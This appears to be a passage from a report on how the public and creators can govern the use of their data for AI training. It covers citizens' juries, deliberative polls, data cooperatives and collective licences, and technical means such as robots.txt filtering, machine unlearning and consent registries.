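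- In England, 47 people discussed who should decide when AI researchers want health data. Ipsos' *NHS AI Lab Public Dialogue on Data Stewardship* (2022) describes four online workshops that compared decisions by experts, by groups of citizens and by each patient. Most participants wanted specialists and members of the public to decide together, but they also valued individual choice.

The most recent jury met in New South Wales in March 2026. Its 30 members advised the state's health department on which organisations should receive health data, what kinds of consent to use, who should bear the costs and get the benefits, and what to tell the public. According to the University of Wollongong's *NSW Citizens’ Jury on health data sharing*, the department is considering the recommendations and will share them with its response.

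### The terms jurors attach

Jurors in different countries attached similar conditions to their support:

- The main purpose is public benefit, and any profit is a by-product.
- People know about the use and can refuse it, usually through an opt-out.
- An independent body reviews requests or supervises the users.
- The organisation can keep the data secure and has a record of doing so.
- The use does not lead to discrimination, and the benefits reach minorities too.
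- Members of the public continue to have a say after the jury has finished.

Paying the people whose data is used hardly comes up, although authors in surveys almost unanimously want payment. Taxpayers fund the NHS, and some people regard its records as a public resource. Patients also don't lose sales when a hospital keeps their scans. Jurors were setting a rule for everybody, and a person may ask for less in that role than when a company wants something she made.

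Conditions on purpose and supervision are much more prominent here than in most surveys, which suggests that people think of them when they have time to consider what could go wrong. But the jurors did not have to give anything up in exchange for these conditions. A jury could demand strict reviews and fast research in the same report without working out how to pay for either.

### What polls found about chatbots and AI glasses

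Participants in the 2023 poll rated several proposals on what chatbots may do with their users' data. The figures show the share in favour of each proposal before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 78% → 78% | 77% → 74% | 73% → 84% | 67% → 75% |
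| Use them if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Use the user's online activity with permission | 84% → 83% | 59% → 58% | 72% → 80% | 68% → 71% |

The discussions cut support for secret use by 7 to 11 points, but the differences between proposals were much larger. After the weekend, support was 40 to 50 points higher if the chatbot's users knew about the use than if it was secret, and another 3 to 7 points higher if they could also delete their history. Notice was also the most important factor in the choice experiments on health data.

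These proposals concern a chatbot that uses a person's conversations to serve that person better, and the first three say that it would "offer the best user experience". Chang and colleagues did not ask about training a model for other customers, which is a different flow of information. A poll of roughly 900 people in Nigeria, India, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Turkey has the same limitation. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported AI agents that remember earlier conversations if users have control and know what is happening.

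In November 2025, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) organised another poll, in which 319 Americans discussed glasses with a built-in AI assistant. Support for letting the wearer decide when the glasses capture anything rose from 72.5% to 85.5%, and opposition to letting the glasses decide rose from 55% to 73%. Participants in a parallel poll in India also strongly supported user control, according to the lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

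Part of the American increase came from people who previously had no opinion. The share who answered "don't know" about user control fell from 10% to 2%. Among people who did have an opinion, support rose from 81% to 87%, about half the headline change. The lab used its control group to check that participants and controls started out alike, but did not publish the controls' later answers, so readers can't subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

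The participants also learned less about data than about other topics. The share who could define a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact, rose from 38% beforehand to 55% afterwards. The share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. Their views on user control may be well considered, but few would have been ready to judge a training licence.

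### Small groups of volunteers

A jury is too small to estimate what a population thinks. If the 34 Manchester jurors had been a random sample, the 71% figure for those who chose an opt-out would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Although the two juries heard the same witnesses, eight of the 17 jurors in one voted at one stage to give patients no choice, compared with five in the other.

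Carter and colleagues reply that juries follow a political logic. Organisers want to give everyone an equal chance of an invitation and to reflect the community's diversity, and they don't claim to measure how common an opinion is. A larger jury would also deliberate less well, because members speak less when they expect someone else to represent their view. This is a good defence of using juries to gather arguments and conditions, but it doesn't justify headlines such as "97% of jurors support data sharing".

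Larger samples don't remove the bias that comes from people choosing whether to take part. Fewer than 2% of the households invited in Australia produced an eligible applicant. In the 2023 poll, 9% of the people YouGov first questioned took part, and they had all joined its panel voluntarily. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education and call them generalisable to the four countries, which is too strong. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool, less than a year after its release, so they were probably more interested in AI than the general population.

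### Who frames the question

Organisers choose the question, the witnesses and the order of events, and each choice can influence the result. In the juries on commercial use, Mary Tully, who directed public engagement for Connected Health Cities and was the study's lead author, opened the proceedings as an impartial speaker. John Ainsworth, the programme's director and a co-author, presented its plans. One juror thought the people running the programme had already made up their minds, and complained that the commercial examples came last, when most people were tired.

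As precautions, the organisers had an independent panel review the materials and a journalist who was wary of commercial use cross-examine the witness who spoke for companies. In a private questionnaire, 32 of the 36 jurors said that the facilitators had not tried to influence them at all, but this is only modest reassurance, since people are unlikely to report an influence they did not notice. The votes are better evidence that the organisers did not control the outcome. Jurors rejected two of the four commercial uses, and support fell for one of the programme's own plans, though most jurors still accepted it.

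The wording of the question can affect a jury before deliberation begins. The Australian AI jury considered under which circumstances, "if any", the health system should use AI. The New South Wales jury was told that the health department shares data with other organisations, and had to say how it should do so. The second wording suits a department that has already decided to share, but jurors who object to any sharing have to challenge the question itself.

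The order in which options are presented also matters. Ipsos presented decisions by experts first, and participants liked the speed and expertise. They noticed the lack of individual choice only after hearing about the alternatives. Organisers could test for this by having two juries hear the same witnesses in different orders. The paired juries in England had the same programme, so comparing them could show the effect of the jurors but not of the programme.

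Sponsors can also affect what gets published. Participants in the AI glasses poll discussed sharing their data in return for better products. The lab's report gives their willingness to share data for AI research only in a table of differences between urban, suburban and rural residents, so readers can't tell what the whole group answered or whether the discussion changed their answers. The omission may be an oversight, but the missing result would have been the most useful one for anyone interested in training data.

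### When informed views and public views differ

Discussion makes participants less like the people they represent. In the 2023 poll, the share of Americans who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose from 50% to 54% after discussion. When the lab recruited a new American sample two years later, the share rose from 38% to 47%. The rise among the first group did not spread to the public, which seems to have become less positive about AI in the meantime.

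Supporters of deliberation would say they want to know what people would think if they were well informed. That is useful for designing a fair rule, but less useful for finding out whether the public will put up with it. National schemes for sharing health records in England and Australia failed for lack of public support, although the law did not forbid them. If six jurors come to support a scheme after three days of evidence, that will not reassure a million patients who first hear of it on the news.

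Jurors also don't all move in the same direction. In Manchester, 17 people became more willing to share data, while two moved towards more control by patients. Some jurors came to opposite conclusions about who should have access after hearing the same witnesses. More information doesn't always turn objectors into supporters, so a developer who convenes a jury for that purpose may be disappointed.

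### What sponsors do with the result

No sponsor described here promised to do what the participants recommended. The Irish jurors had not received a government response by February 2025, when they sent two ministers an open letter asking for one. Meta lists "Share results and implement the findings" as a stage of its forums, but the company decides which findings to implement.

Some sponsors do follow a jury's advice. Melbourne's city council asked a citizens' jury how to allocate its 10-year budget of 5 billion Australian dollars, and accepted nearly all of the jury's recommendations. The council had to adopt a budget anyway, so the recommendations were useful to it, whereas an AI company can carry on without a jury's advice. A sponsor could make a jury's work harder to ignore by promising beforehand to respond publicly to every recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for each refusal.

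### The missing jury of creators

No published citizens' jury or deliberative poll appears to have asked writers, artists, musicians or programmers about AI training. Juries drawn from the general public are a poor substitute. If one adult in fifty earned a living from creative work, a random draw of 30 people would include none of them about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰).

The interviews by Gero and colleagues come closest to this kind of deliberation, but each of the 33 writers spoke to a researcher alone. One novelist thought that nobody could enforce a ban on competing uses, but did not discuss this with an engineer. The professionals who wanted payment did not have to reach an agreement with the writers who would ask less of a non-profit. Hearing evidence for a few days might also change what creators ask for.

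A collecting society could draw 40 members by lot, with quotas for income, type of work and attitude to AI. These jurors could hear from a developer, a lawyer, an author who has licensed her books and one who has refused, then consider under what conditions, if any, developers should train on members' work. They could recommend standard terms, though it is unclear whether those terms could bind a member who disagreed. Finding the right people to invite would be harder than for a jury of patients, because no census counts the hobbyists, fan fiction writers and unpaid programmers whose work also ends up in training data, and few of them belong to a collecting society.

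## Data cooperatives and collective licences

Unlike a citizens' jury, which disbands after delivering its recommendations, a data cooperative keeps its members, can consult them again when circumstances change, and can sign a contract with a developer. Choirs, language communities and authors' societies have built standing organisations that do some of this, though few are cooperatives in the strict sense. Contributors can decide more than whether to accept or refuse a use, but each gives up part of the decision to other people.

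### From a vote to a licence

*Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) applies the term "data cooperative" only to organisations that follow the traditional principles of the cooperative movement and whose members contribute data voluntarily, control its use together and share the benefits. The cooperative looks after the pooled data for its members but does not own it, and its leaders have a fiduciary duty to put the members' interests first.

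Members of a data cooperative agree to its bylaws and usually get one vote each, however much data they contribute. They elect a board, and either the board or a vote of all members decides which uses to allow and at what price. Staff write the decision into a licence that developers must sign to get the data. The income covers running costs, and the members share the rest or spend it on something they have agreed on.

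Members can have equal votes without getting equal money. User Cooperative, an American start-up building a web browser, planned to share its profits by use:

member's dividend = year's profit × (member's clicks ÷ all members' clicks)

*How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) includes a case study in which the founder of one cooperative describes its plan. Each member has one vote for every board seat and every proposal, including changes to the privacy policy. To prevent an early takeover, nobody votes until the cooperative has 1.5 million members and 15 million dollars of cumulative revenue. At those thresholds, it would have taken in 10 dollars per member since its foundation, before costs. Early members therefore own part of a company they cannot yet influence, and their shares may never be worth much.

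According to Mendonça and colleagues, each user of MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, sets the rules for who may see their own records, while a general assembly governs the organisation. This protects members who disagree with the majority. If 600 of 1,000 members want to license their data to a drug company, the other 400 can withhold theirs, which makes the dataset smaller.

Members can't always divide the data like this. Nobody can remove one alto's voice from a choir recording, so the singers have to agree on which AI uses they accept before the recording can be shared.

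### Trusts, unions and collecting societies

People often use "data trust" and "data cooperative" interchangeably, but they place the decision in different hands.

| Organisation | Who decides | What it does | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each | Pools data, sets the rules and shares the benefits | Slow decisions, and members who lose interest |
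| Data trust | Trustees, who must act in the beneficiaries' interests | Manages data under a founding deed | Beneficiaries may have little say |
| Data union | Negotiators with a mandate from the members | Bargains with buyers over money or privacy | A narrow focus on payment |
| Collecting society | A board answerable to its members | Licenses many works at once and shares out the fees | One set of terms for everybody |

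The categories overlap, since a cooperative can act as the trustee of a data trust. Nicole and colleagues recommend this arrangement as a way to give beneficiaries a voice. They also report that very few data unions exist. Collecting societies are much older, and many belong to their members, but EU law lets them tie voting rights to length of membership and fees received, so a successful songwriter may have more influence than a beginner.

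Ordinary users may care less about these distinctions than the people who design the organisations. In *Balancing Privacy and Data Utilization*, Lassak, Püschel and colleagues described various data trustees, intermediaries that manage access to people's data, to 714 people in Germany and 1,036 in the United States. About 30% rejected the idea altogether. Anonymity, the expected benefits and the recipient of the data influenced acceptance most, while who operated and supervised the trustee mattered less. But the operator was always a government body, a business or a non-profit, and no trustee was controlled by its users, so the study does not show whether giving users a vote would have persuaded any of the 30%.

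### Fifteen choirs and their recordings

The Choral AI Dataset is one of the few cases in which contributors discussed detailed terms for a generative model trained on their performances. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook, and 15 community choirs around the UK recorded it for *The Call*, an exhibition that opened at the Serpentine gallery in London in autumn 2024. Herndon and Dryhurst then worked with researchers at IRCAM, a French music institute, and engineers from Stability AI to train models that sing like a choir.

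*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the gallery found out what the singers wanted. The gallery set up a trusted data intermediary, a body that stands between the contributors and the developers. Its members were curators, lawyers and an independent data steward, Jennifer Ding. Ding first held open meetings on Zoom to explain how training works. The singers then filled in a survey about their preferences, and some of them voted on licence terms.

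The survey instructions told the singers that their recordings "will be used to train an AI model". The choirs had agreed to record for that purpose, so the question was what else could be done with the recordings. Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst making the exhibition model, while over 25% were uncomfortable with other people training on the recordings. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to transparency about the project. Familiarity could also explain it, since the artists had travelled to every choir to record.

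Given these figures, the singers needed a collective procedure. In a choir of 40 whose members decide independently, if each has a 4% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20%. If each has a 25% chance, the chance that nobody objects is practically zero. Requiring everyone to agree would probably block a later use, and any other rule could override some singers.

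Most respondents (92%) wanted credit for their choir, but only 34% wanted it for themselves. A label also has room for the names of fifteen choirs, but not for those of several hundred singers.

#### The vote on licence terms

For the vote, the steward used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements to agree with, disagree with or pass on. Participants can add their own statements, and the software groups people who vote alike. The vote began with 20 statements about possible users and uses of the dataset and the model. Two of the three groups that emerged opposed public sharing and commercial use, while the third was more permissive. Yet 90% of voters agreed to share the dataset with anyone who complied with the licence, and around 80% were interested in sharing for non-commercial purposes with credit, provided users shared their own results under the same terms.

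Only 37 of the project's hundreds of singers voted, so 90% means about 33 people. The survey probably drew just over 100 responses in total, although the paper's wording suggests more than 100 from each of the 15 choirs, which would mean over 1,500 singers. If so, participation fell from hundreds of singers to about a hundred and then to 37 within one well-staffed project. Mendonça and colleagues expect members' engagement to be a problem as cooperatives grow, but it was already a problem in this small group.

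#### What became of the answers

The intermediary turned the results into two legal documents. In a performance rights agreement, the singers use their rights as performers to set terms on permitted uses, kinds of user, security, credit and payment. A data rights mandate lets the soloists ask the intermediary to exercise their data protection rights for them. The soloists' voices are identifiable because each had their own microphone.

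The licence that Serpentine (2025) then wrote for users of the dataset contains most of the conditions that came up in the interviews with writers:

- Users may train models only for their own non-commercial art, research, education or private purposes.
- Anyone with a commercial purpose must apply in writing and name the people involved.
- Public uses must carry a credit.
- Users may not pass on the recordings or extract the soloists.
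- Anyone who publishes a model must let others reuse it on non-commercial, share-alike terms.
- The licence runs for an agreed period, after which the user must delete the recordings.

This is far more than an opt-in, and it seems to follow the two cautious groups. But Serpentine alone decides on commercial requests under the licence, without a vote by the choirs, so the arrangement is closer to a trust than to a cooperative, although Dryhurst told BCS's *The Call at the Serpentine* that the team had not settled whether a trust was the best framework. The licence also places no limits on anything a user could lawfully do without permission, so a British university could probably rely on the exception for non-commercial research and ignore some of the conditions. At the end of the period, users must delete the recordings but not the models they have trained, which raises the question of how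 much any licence can control after training.

Few developers had used the licence by the following spring. A May 2025 copy of Serpentine's *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* lists 21 downloads in the previous month. Only a 5.8-gigabyte preview of the full dataset, which is about 240 gigabytes, was available. The card and the licence both had a placeholder instead of a link to the code of conduct, so users had to accept rules that they could not read there. These are small faults in an experiment, but they show how much administrative work remains after the singers have voted.

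### Terms for voice data on the Mozilla Data Collective

Volunteers for Common Voice, a project of the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, record sentences for anyone to use. More than half a million people have contributed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026), though Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) put the number above a million. Once generative AI became big business, some of the communities that had freely given recordings asked who was benefiting from them. Some still wanted open licences, while others wanted more control or money.

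The Mozilla Data Collective, which opened in November 2025, lets each community pick its own terms. A community can share a dataset with everyone, ask for credit, limit use to education or research, restrict access by region, or charge a fee. By May 2026, more than 190 organisations had listed over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages, according to Mozilla Foundation (2026). They include oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon, and Romansh newspapers from Switzerland. Organisations can also require people to apply and explain their intended use before downloading a dataset. The platform began offering paid datasets on 30 July 2026. The organisation that uploads a dataset keeps the whole licence fee, and the downloader pays a further 5% to the platform.

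The choices organisations make on the platform are more detailed than a robots.txt refusal, and they are evidence of what those organisations want because the terms apply to actual users. Counting the datasets under each kind of licence before and after payment became possible would show whether communities that had shared openly did so out of conviction or because they had no alternative.

Mozilla Data Collective is a British social enterprise, not a cooperative, and its customers are organisations. People who record speech for a dataset have no vote unless their organisation gives them one, and the licence fee goes to the uploader. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Terms of Service* (2025) requires uploaders to guarantee that they have everybody's consent, but does not require them to share the income. Several early sellers are data companies. One of them, Pangeanic, lists TAUS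 and Karya among the others. A paid licence from such a company may be fair to the speakers, but the platform's terms don't ensure it.

Enforcement also falls to the uploader. Each licence is a contract between the uploader and the downloader, and under the 2025 terms Mozilla may monitor compliance but has no obligation to do so. Mozilla can remove an offender from the platform, but a village archive in Cameroon that suspects a company of breaking its terms would have to bring its own lawsuit. In Entrepreneur UK's *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, the collective's founder, EM Lewis-Jong, said there is still some chance of bad actors despite contracts, technical checks and vigilant users.

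### Guardianship of Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, rejects the assumption that the individual speaker's permission matters most. It has made speech tools for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Kukutai (2024), a scholar of Māori data, explains in *Science* that New Zealand law recognises the language as a taonga, or treasure, belonging to the Māori people. If the language belongs to a people, one speaker's consent cannot settle who may build a product from it.

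The broadcaster Te Hiku Media uses the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. Under the version for Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media is the guardian of all data users share. It may use the recordings to improve its own pronunciation and speech recognition models, and only for purposes that fit Māori customs and help to revive the language. For Kaituhi, a transcription tool, it forbids any attempt to use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, the broadcaster promises to prioritise requests from Indigenous communities and their supporters.

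Te Hiku refuses an ordinary open licence because unrestricted access favours whoever already has the most money and computers. A large company could use the recordings to sell the language back to its speakers. A generous payment would not remove this objection, so a survey that varied only the price would miss it.

Users of the apps have to trust the guardian, though, because the licence can change. Te Hiku calls it a living licence, and the Kaituhi version will evolve "as we see fit". For people who have listened to the station for decades, trust in Te Hiku may be a better safeguard than a ballot. The same arrangement would be less reassuring from an organisation without that history.

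Other communities have kept their data open but put heavier obligations on richer users. Open Future's *NOODL* (2026) examines the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which African language communities helped develop. The licence builds on the Creative Commons licences but varies the obligations with the user's location and economic position. Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* describes terms that require users in the Global North to give something back, such as money, partnerships or know-how.

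Each new licence makes it harder to combine datasets. The choral licence requires anyone who publishes a model trained on its data to use one particular Creative Commons licence. If another dataset requires a different one, a developer who trains on both cannot lawfully publish the model. Communities that set precise conditions therefore have fewer users for their data.

### Collective licences for text

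Collecting societies offer a developer one contract for a great many works. In a survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, 81% of the UK authors who replied wanted to be part of a collective licensing scheme for AI. The share among all authors is probably lower, since the society would help to run such a scheme. The result still differs from a general demand for consent and payment, because these authors accepted that somebody else would negotiate for them.

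Collective licences for AI uses have begun to appear. In 2024 the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States added some AI uses to its annual licences for companies, but only for use inside the company that buys the licence. In April 2025 Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced that it was developing a licence for training generative models with the societies that represent authors and publishers. The Swedish music society STIM launched a licence for training AI on songs in September 2025.

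A collecting society normally licenses only the works of people who have authorised it. Some European countries also allow extended collective licences, under which a representative society can license the works of non-members. Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires that non-members be able to exclude their works easily and at any time. An extended licence is therefore a paid opt-out scheme, and authors who never hear of it stay in. If 81% were the true share of authors who would accept inclusion, the scheme would include about one author in five against their wishes unless they objected.

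Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree on extended collective licences for AI training in November 2024 and withdrew it in January 2025 after creators objected. The support for collective licensing found in a survey evidently did not extend to a state-designed scheme that would have enrolled people without asking them.

Even authors who willingly join a collecting society can set few conditions. A poet who would let universities but not companies use her work usually has to accept the society's terms or withdraw it. A society could let members choose from a few standard options, such as allowing only research or forbidding imitation of living authors. This would cost more to run, and developers would have to keep works under different options separate, but it would reflect how much contributors differ in interviews and choice experiments.

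### Bargaining with a developer who has other sources

Organising contributors does not by itself make a developer pay. A developer will offer at most what the pooled data adds to its model's value, which is little for ordinary prose. If all 13,574 authors in the British survey each contributed a novel, they would supply only about 1.2% of GPT-3's training data, and an even smaller share for newer models.

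Pools of text might earn more by negotiating together. Suppose 20 pools are partial substitutes for one another, and a model is worth 100 million dollars with all 20, 99 million with any 19, and 60 million with none. A pool that negotiates alone can get at most 1 million, so all 20 negotiating separately would get at most 20 million in total. If they negotiate as one, they can ask for up to 40 million. But competition authorities may object to sellers setting prices jointly, which is why American music societies such as ASCAP have long operated under antitrust settlements.

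Even a large total fee can leave each author with little. A fee of 1 million dollars shared equally among the 13,574 authors would give each about 74 dollars before the society deducted its costs. Authors who value control more than income may not mind, but the survey respondents put payment first.

A small pool has more bargaining power when it holds something that developers can't find elsewhere. English text can't replace recordings of spoken Mada, for example. But a developer may expect few customers for a Mada speech model, in which case the recordings are worth little to it. Bargaining power also depends on control of access. A choir can refuse to hand over unpublished recordings, but a novelist's book is already in shops and libraries. If courts decide that training is fair use, a developer can buy a copy and train on it without a licence.

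Most of these organisations have also not yet had to cover their costs from their own income. The Mozilla Foundation has committed up to 10 million dollars to its data collective. To earn that sum from a 5% fee, the platform would need 200 million dollars in licence sales. TRANSFER, a former digital art gallery that its artists are turning into a cooperative, spent a year choosing its legal form and governance and has relied on grants, according to Nicole and colleagues. Its members plan to negotiate terms for AI training together once their archive is large enough to attract interest.

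Building on an existing institution avoids some of the work of recruiting members. In the Indian state of Kerala, a pilot project for sharing farm data worked through a cooperative bank where more than 1,000 farmers were already registered, and the bank and local self-help groups kept control of the data. Farmers benefited immediately, including through better access to buyers and prices above the market rate. Writers' unions, choirs and language broadcasters have the same advantage over a start-up, which must first persuade large numbers of strangers to join.

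## Turning conditions into limits on training and use

A choir or a collecting society can negotiate detailed terms, but the developer still has to carry them out. The table lists the conditions contributors name most often and the stage at which a developer could honour each one.

| Condition | When a developer can honour it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Before training, by leaving out work whose owner has refused | Copies on other people's sites |
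| Credit | In a list of sources, or beside an answer that quotes a page | Outputs that draw on the whole of the training data |
| Compensation | Before training, or whenever a request names the contributor | Pages with no identifiable author |
| Purpose and kind of user | While the model runs on the developer's own servers | Models that anyone can download |
| Duration | At the end of the term, by deleting the data | Models already trained |
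| Withdrawal | At the next training run | Models already trained |

### Applying refusals to old data

Developers who respect robots.txt usually do so only when they crawl. If a novelist blocks AI crawlers in 2025, pages a crawler copied in 2019 stay in the datasets. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model whose weights anyone can download, also applied these blocks to old copies.

*Apertus* (2025) describes how its team ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large web datasets, then took the top million English and the top million non-English domains. In January 2025, the team fetched the current robots.txt file of every site it could still reach. If the file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the blocked pages from all the crawls made between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens (the small pieces of text that a model learns from) and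 4% of those in other languages.

The team treated a missing file as permission. It did not check sites outside the top million, so a refusal on a small personal blog had no effect. Sites that had gone offline also stayed in the data, so an author who had closed her blog to get away from crawlers would count as having agreed.

The choice of default matters far more for images. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a newer version that also learns from pictures, and compares two rules for one large image dataset. Excluding pictures from sites known to refuse would remove about 2% of the dataset, while keeping only pictures from sites whose robots.txt file the team had on record would remove about 96%. For nearly all the pictures, the team didn't know whether the source site refused. Some other datasets list only the address of the company that stores the picture, and the team recorded that it could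 not check those for refusals.

### What the refusals cost in performance

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compares models with 1.5 billion weights trained with and without data from sites that have refused. The difference in general knowledge was close to zero, but models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the data excluded major publishers.

The experiment used the refusals in force in January 2025, and the larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, so the result may not hold for bigger models or for a web with many more refusals. It still weakens the argument that developers cannot respect opt-outs and build good models. But it also suggests that an individual blogger's refusal will put little pressure on a developer, since a general model hardly needs her text, while medical publishers have much more bargaining power.

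### Contracts and models that anyone can download

A contract can set a fee, an end date or a ban on commercial use. The developer can enforce a limit on what the model is used for while it runs on the developer's own servers, by refusing requests, vetting business customers and closing accounts. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computer, and the developer cannot see what these users do or take the copies back. A licence that forbids certain uses may still bind them legally, but to enforce it somebody has to find the offender and sue.

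The Apertus 1.5 team dealt with this by excluding data whose licence allowed only non-commercial or research use, along with data under share-alike terms. This respects the owners' terms, but it also leaves out work whose owners would allow some uses. If a poet chose a non-commercial licence so that universities could train on her work, a model made by researchers and open to all would still not include her poems. Developers who publish weights can honour purpose limits only by excluding the data, which is a good reason to ask contributors whether they would accept a public model before asking them about purposes.

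End dates have a similar weakness. Under the licences Cambridge University Press planned, developers would delete the books when the term ended but keep the models they had built. A contributor could also ask for a date by which the developer must stop using the model. AI companies replace their models often, so this might be less of a burden than it seems, but the date would again have no effect on weights that other people had already downloaded.

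### Taking data out of a finished model

The sure way to remove a contributor's work from a model is to retrain the model without it. *QUAIL* (2026) estimates that this takes weeks or months of computing time on specialised chips, and no developer would do this for one novelist's request. A developer that trains new models anyway can collect withdrawal requests and apply them all in the next training run.

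Machine unlearning is a substitute for retraining the model without the withdrawn material, and it takes less compute. The developer adjusts the finished model's weights so that it can no longer reproduce the material or answer questions about it, while trying to leave everything else intact. Many methods do this with a little extra training that makes the unwanted answers less likely. The changes to individual weights are often tiny, and compressing the model can erase them.

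Companies compress models to run them more cheaply. They round each weight, commonly from 16 bits to 4, which leaves only 16 possible values. Suppose that rounding keeps only multiples of 0.1, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.497. Both round to 0.5, so the weight in the compressed model is the same as if unlearning had never happened. A weight that starts at a permitted value has to move more than half the distance to the next one before it rounds differently.

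*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) gives realistic sizes for a model with 8 billion weights. Unlearning changes a typical weight by about 0.000001, while the permitted values lie about 0.00084 apart. If the weights are spread evenly between those values, only about one in 840 rounds differently after unlearning:

0.000001 ÷ 0.00084 ≈ 0.12%

The same paper cites a 2025 experiment in which 4-bit compression brought back up to 83% of the removed knowledge.

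*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven methods on a model of this size with three sets of material, including news articles. Compression to 8 bits did no harm. At 4 bits, removed content came back even in models that had passed an audit before compression. No single method removed the content thoroughly, kept the model useful and survived compression. When Khan and Sohel pushed for robustness, accuracy collapsed on material the model was supposed to keep.

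Newer methods do better. *Forgetting That Sticks* sets a minimum size for each change, so that rounding cannot undo it. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (September 2026) reports much more durable removal while keeping the model about as useful. Each paper tests its own method on a few standard benchmarks, so it is too early to rely on either for an actual withdrawal request. A regulator checking such a request should at least test the compressed version that customers use.

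Even perfect results on these tests would satisfy only some contributors. The tests measure whether a model can still produce particular text or facts, which matters to a data subject when a model can reveal her address. But a photographer whose pictures helped a model learn what mist looks like has no particular text or fact to test for, and she may object mainly to the company's continued profit from her work.

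Developers can prevent some copying during training instead. The Apertus team left 2% of tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. The 50 preceding tokens determine whether a token is left out, so the same tokens are left out in every copy of a passage, and the model has to predict them without having been trained on them there. In a passage of 500 tokens, about ten are left out. If the model predicted each correctly half the time, it would reproduce the whole passage exactly about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). This respects a wish not to be copied word for word, but the model still learns from the passage.

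### Checking permission at each request

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose "nuanced opt-in", which bars AI use of a work until its rights holder permits it. The rights holder can permit particular uses at training, when a user generates something, and when the user shares the result. Permission to train is still a yes or no, so most of the detailed choices apply when a user generates something.

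Rights holders enter their terms in a database called the consent registry, where they can set an end date, change the terms or revoke them. When a user types a request, one AI agent picks out the artists, songs or other works it names. A second agent checks whether anyone holds rights in them, looks up the terms and compares those terms with the request. If all the terms allow it, the system generates the song or picture and logs the result so that the rights holders can receive credit and payment. If not, it suggests how to change the request instead.

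For example, a user might ask for "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. The registry has an entry for Grimes, but her terms allow her voice only on the user's own material, so the request fails. It would have failed anyway, because the song is not in the registry.

Withdrawing permission works best when the limit applies to requests. A singer who revokes her permission can have requests that name her blocked the same day, regardless of what the model learned from her recordings.

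#### Identification

The agents need a name to look up in the registry, but a user who asks for "a smoky-voiced London singer with a big ballad about a break-up" may get much the same result without naming anybody. Hutiri and colleagues suggest steering vague requests towards particular artists. The registry also has to list the right owners, and they may disagree. If a singer allows a use and her label forbids it, somebody has to decide which entry counts. Hutiri and colleagues leave open who would run the registry and how it would work across countries with different laws.

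They also acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately agents can check requests, and that users will try to trick them. If a service received a million requests a day that named an artist who had refused, and the agents missed only 1% of them, it would produce 10,000 unauthorised songs daily.

#### Trust

Hutiri and colleagues argue that consent to training demands a "disproportionate" amount of trust in developers. Their scheme reduces that amount, but rights holders must still trust the developer to send every request through the agents. Rights holders can ask the registry for reports, but a request that bypassed the agents would not appear in them, so an outside auditor would need access to the developer's own records. At the last stage, the system also depends on users to say truthfully where they plan to publish. If a model can be downloaded, its users can run it without the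 agents.

Contributors would also have to fill in the terms. In *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) showed seven heart patients two consent forms. One fit on a single screen, and the other let them choose, over several screens, which recipients could have each kind of data. Most preferred the longer form, although some remarked on the time it took. They wanted detailed control mainly over recipients they distrusted, such as insurers, and were happy with a shortcut for doctors and researchers. Seven people are too few to establish much, but a registry could easily offer both detailed choices and a shortcut.

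### Payment and credit when nobody can trace the source

A developer can pay for a licensed book before training. A registry could trigger a payment whenever a request names an artist, but most outputs name nobody. When a chatbot writes a cover letter, it draws on patterns from a vast number of documents, and no established method can divide the credit among their authors. A system can, however, credit a page that it looks up and quotes, because it has the page's address.

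Even the address may not lead to a person, because most web pages do not state their author in a form that software can read (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025, *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*). To pay the author, the developer would need to know where to send the money as well as the author's name.

Kandpal and Raffel also estimated the cost of hiring people to write the training text of 64 models from scratch. They assumed 30 words a minute, with no time for thought, at 3.85 dollars an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate a 70,000-word novel costs about 150 dollars. The text would still cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models on it, and more than a year's revenue for three of the ten companies they examined.

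The estimate gives a sense of how much labour the models depend on, but it is a poor guide to a fair price because it measures neither what a writer would accept nor what her text adds to a model.

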